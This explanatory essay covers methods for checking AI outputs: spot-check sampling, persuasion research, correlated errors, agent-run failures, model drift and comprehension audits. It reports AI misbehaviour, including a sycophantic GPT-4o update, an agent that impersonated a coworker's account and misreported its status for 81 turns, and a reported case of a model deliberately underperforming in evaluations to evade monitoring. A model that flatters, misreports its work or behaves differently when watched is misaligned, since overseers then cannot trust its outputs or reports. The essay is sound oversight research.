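In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then withdrew the update because the model had become excessively flattering. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet and received an admiring reply. That fault was obvious enough for the public to notice. A model that favored plausible but wrong complaint labels would attract much less attention.

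To find out whether a model's errors have become harder to see, the company should test its reviewers on errors the current model made. An expert with no time limit could first examine a random sample of the model's outputs. The company could then give the same sample to an ordinary reviewer and count how many of the errors found by the expert the reviewer also catches.

### Many claims and little time

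Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human persuasion in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In text conversations about British policy, frontier models moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did. The models also wrote much more, making about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the models to the length and speed of human messages, the number of claims fell to about 12, and the models were no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

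People seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that an automated fact-checker found inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. Knowing more about the issue helped a little. The models' advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more and 7.0 among those who knew less.

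The participants in the persuasion research weren't asked to look for errors and didn't know whether their partner was an AI system. Most policy questions also have no correct answer to compare with an opinion. A reviewer usually has the source, and the crowdworkers in Irons and colleagues' experiment caught about four in five errors when they saw passages from it. The persuasion results are most relevant to a reviewer who has only a long justification to go on. Most of the effect on opinions had faded by a follow-up five to ten months later, but that wouldn't help a reviewer who decides within minutes.

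A company could limit a rationale to one or two claims, each with its location in the source. The experiment suggests that this would make the rationale less persuasive, but it didn't test whether shorter rationales help anyone catch errors.

### When the label, rationale and tag share a mistake

If the model overlooks "didn't" in the cancelled-plan complaint, its rationale and tag may be wrong in the same way as its label. The reviewer then sees all three agree because of one misreading. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

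When a second check agrees with a model's label, the reviewer can't tell from the agreement alone whether the check is independent or shares the model's misunderstanding. Agreement is weaker evidence if the misunderstanding is shared. Suppose 2% of labels are wrong, and the second check agrees with 95% of the correct ones. If the check is independent and agrees with only 10% of the wrong labels, the chance that a label is wrong falls to 0.2% when the two agree. If it shares the model's misunderstanding and agrees with 80% of the wrong labels, the chance falls only to 1.7%.

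*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 95 failed runs in which several AI agents worked together on tasks with many steps. In 44 of them, an agent had checked the work and wrongly approved it. Some checkers used the same inputs and reached the same wrong decision. Others approved a good solution to the wrong task, because an earlier agent had passed on a garbled version of the question. In ten runs, the failure began with a garbled question like this, and the agents that wrote the answer never saw the original.

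A second model may also repeat the first one's mistake. So may the same model under different settings, as often happened in Yorke's experiment. The check therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on the model's reading of the text, such as a label the reviewer chose before seeing the model's or a search for negative words. For the cancelled-plan complaint, billing records might settle the matter without the text by showing whether the company charged the customer twice or charged for a cancelled plan. Even these checks can fail if the codebook is out of date, because the model and a careful reviewer will both apply the wrong definition.

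### A slant across the batch

Some errors are visible only across many outputs. A complaint such as "My bill was higher than I expected" could reasonably be labelled "overcharge" or "unclear bill". Suppose a batch contains 1,000 such complaints, and experienced staff would divide them equally between the two labels, but the model labels 900 of them "unclear bill". Each label is defensible, so a reviewer has no reason to mark any of them wrong. The company will still report 400 fewer overcharges than its staff would have found, and managers may redesign the bill when they should correct the charges. GPT-4's suggestions similarly shifted the totals in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment.

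To find a slant, the company has to compare totals. A random sample of 300 contains about 30 of the ambiguous complaints, and the model will have labeled about 27 of them "unclear bill". Staff who label the same 30 without seeing the model's labels will use "unclear bill" for about 15, an obvious difference. A milder slant is much harder to detect. If the model used "unclear bill" 60% of the time, the company would need about 200 ambiguous complaints, and so a random sample of about 2,000, for an 80% chance of distinguishing this from an even split.

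### A fault passed along an agent run

Long agent runs have a similar problem, because each step can follow sensibly from a much earlier mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some files. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different coworker and waited. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply.

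Waiting after asking a question is sensible, so each of those 81 turns looks harmless on its own. A reviewer who opened five of the run's 98 agent actions at random would have about a 5% chance of seeing the account change.

In the 95 failed runs, the fault typically occurred about a fifth of the way through and took another two thirds of the run to produce a visible result. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. Sometimes an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the mistaken belief or plan. For example, an agent might choose a new action but keep the belief that had caused the problem.

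A final answer also doesn't always show where it came from. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and in 25 of those the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Someone reading only the answer couldn't tell, but a simple text search of the logs found every crash.

The counts of faults and ignored evidence need more caution than the crash count. A language model, Claude, analyzed the runs, and no human annotators checked whether people would agree with its analysis. In 59% of the runs that already had a human label for where the fault began, though, Claude's label was within one step of it. The sample wasn't random and contained only failures. Successful runs may also contain evidence that agents ignored, so a reviewer can't assume that a contradiction in the log means the answer is wrong.

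Still, the analysis suggests reviewing the whole run as one item. A reviewer could compare the result with the original request and search the log for observations that contradict it. The company could also require a source for every fact the agent stores. By the model's assessment, a separate judge that read the unused evidence could have caught 70 of the 95 faults, compared with 31 for human review. Nobody reran the agents with these checks, so the figures are informed guesses.

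### After the model or the inputs change

A random sample is evidence about the batch it came from. If the company changes the model, edits the prompt or starts selling a new product, last month's result may no longer apply. Suppose a fifth of next month's complaints concern a new product, and the model mislabels 15% of those and still mislabels 2% of the rest. The overall error rate rises to 4.6%, above the company's limit, although the model is the same.

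Sometimes the supplier changes the model after a company has checked it. A company that had checked GPT-4o's replies before the April 2025 update would have had no evidence about how the updated model behaved. Small changes to the company's own set-up can also matter, as the differences between Yorke's configurations showed.

To catch a change in the model, the company can keep a fixed set of complaints with known labels and run it through every new version. The reviewer then needs to check only the labels that changed. The fixed set won't catch a change in the complaints customers send, so the company also needs fresh random samples. Suppose it checks 75 new labels a week, the reviewer detects 60% of errors, and four confirmed errors in a week trigger a full investigation. With 2% of labels wrong, the company would get a false alert about one week in 75. If the error rate jumped to 8%, it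 would have about an even chance of noticing in any given week and an 87% chance within three weeks, but it would send out wrong labels until then.

### Systems that behave differently when checked

Sampling works because the items a reviewer checks are like the rest. If a system makes fewer errors when it is under review, the sample measures only how it behaves under review. Suppose a reviewer checks 300 labels from a batch of 10,000 and all 300 are correct, but 5% of the other 9,700 are wrong. Using the rule of three, she would conclude that the batch contains at most about 100 wrong labels, when it contains 485. Checking more items under the same conditions wouldn't reveal the higher error rate.

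Ordinary spot-checks have some protection against a model that behaves differently when it's being checked, because the model has already labeled the complaints when the company draws its sample. Trial periods, announced audits, special test sets and supervision of an agent while it works don't have this protection. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

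The company should therefore sample everyday work and choose the samples only after the system has produced them. It can also compare the error rate in tests with the rate in everyday work. A large gap would be a warning, though it might only mean that everyday inputs are harder.

### Auditing what the staff understand

When AI systems produce more research than anyone can read, checking individual outputs may not show whether anyone understands the work as a whole. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes testing the people responsible for the work. Independent auditors would choose a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to how a laboratory trains its models, and study its code, results and history. They would then question the people responsible in a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes. Those being questioned could use AI tools to find and display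 material, but not to analyze it or generate answers.

Together, the contributors would have to show that they thoroughly understand the design, implementation and process, and that they know the findings well. They wouldn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since often nobody can. The auditors would give little notice, because they would be checking what the team understood when it approved the work. After a failed audit, the laboratory would have to pause any release that depends on the contribution until the team fixed the problem.

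Auditing a team's comprehension addresses some of the gaps that a spot-check leaves. A contribution can include hundreds of agent runs, and auditors can ask how one result led to the next. They can also find out whether the people who approved a technical result were competent to judge it. But under the proposed grading rules, errors of scientific judgment don't count as failures of comprehension, so a team that can clearly explain a mistaken analysis could pass.

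The proposal also relies on sampling. If one contribution in ten would fail, 22 random audits give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure, assuming the auditors recognize every failure. If they recognized 60%, they would need 38 audits for the same chance. The proposed trial, with 22 audits over three months, would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, about 45 hours per audit.

Nobody has yet run such a trial, and the proposal's two worked examples are fictional. Its data come from open-source AI projects on GitHub. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines of reviewed code fell to 36% of its earlier level for code with signs of AI use and 46% for other code. This suggests reviewers give each line less attention, but it doesn't measure what they understand. Because the number fell in both groups, AI-written code can't be the whole explanation.

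The proposal cites two experiments that bear more directly on its reasoning. In one, from 1996, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. In the other, a randomized experiment from 2026, developers who used AI while learning a programming library understood the library less well. Both make the idea plausible, but neither tested whether auditors can use an oral examination to tell who understands their work. A trial in which every team passed couldn't settle that, because the teams might understand their work or the auditors might be asking the wrong questions. A trial could test this by including some volunteers who had only skimmed the work and seeing whether the auditors failed them.
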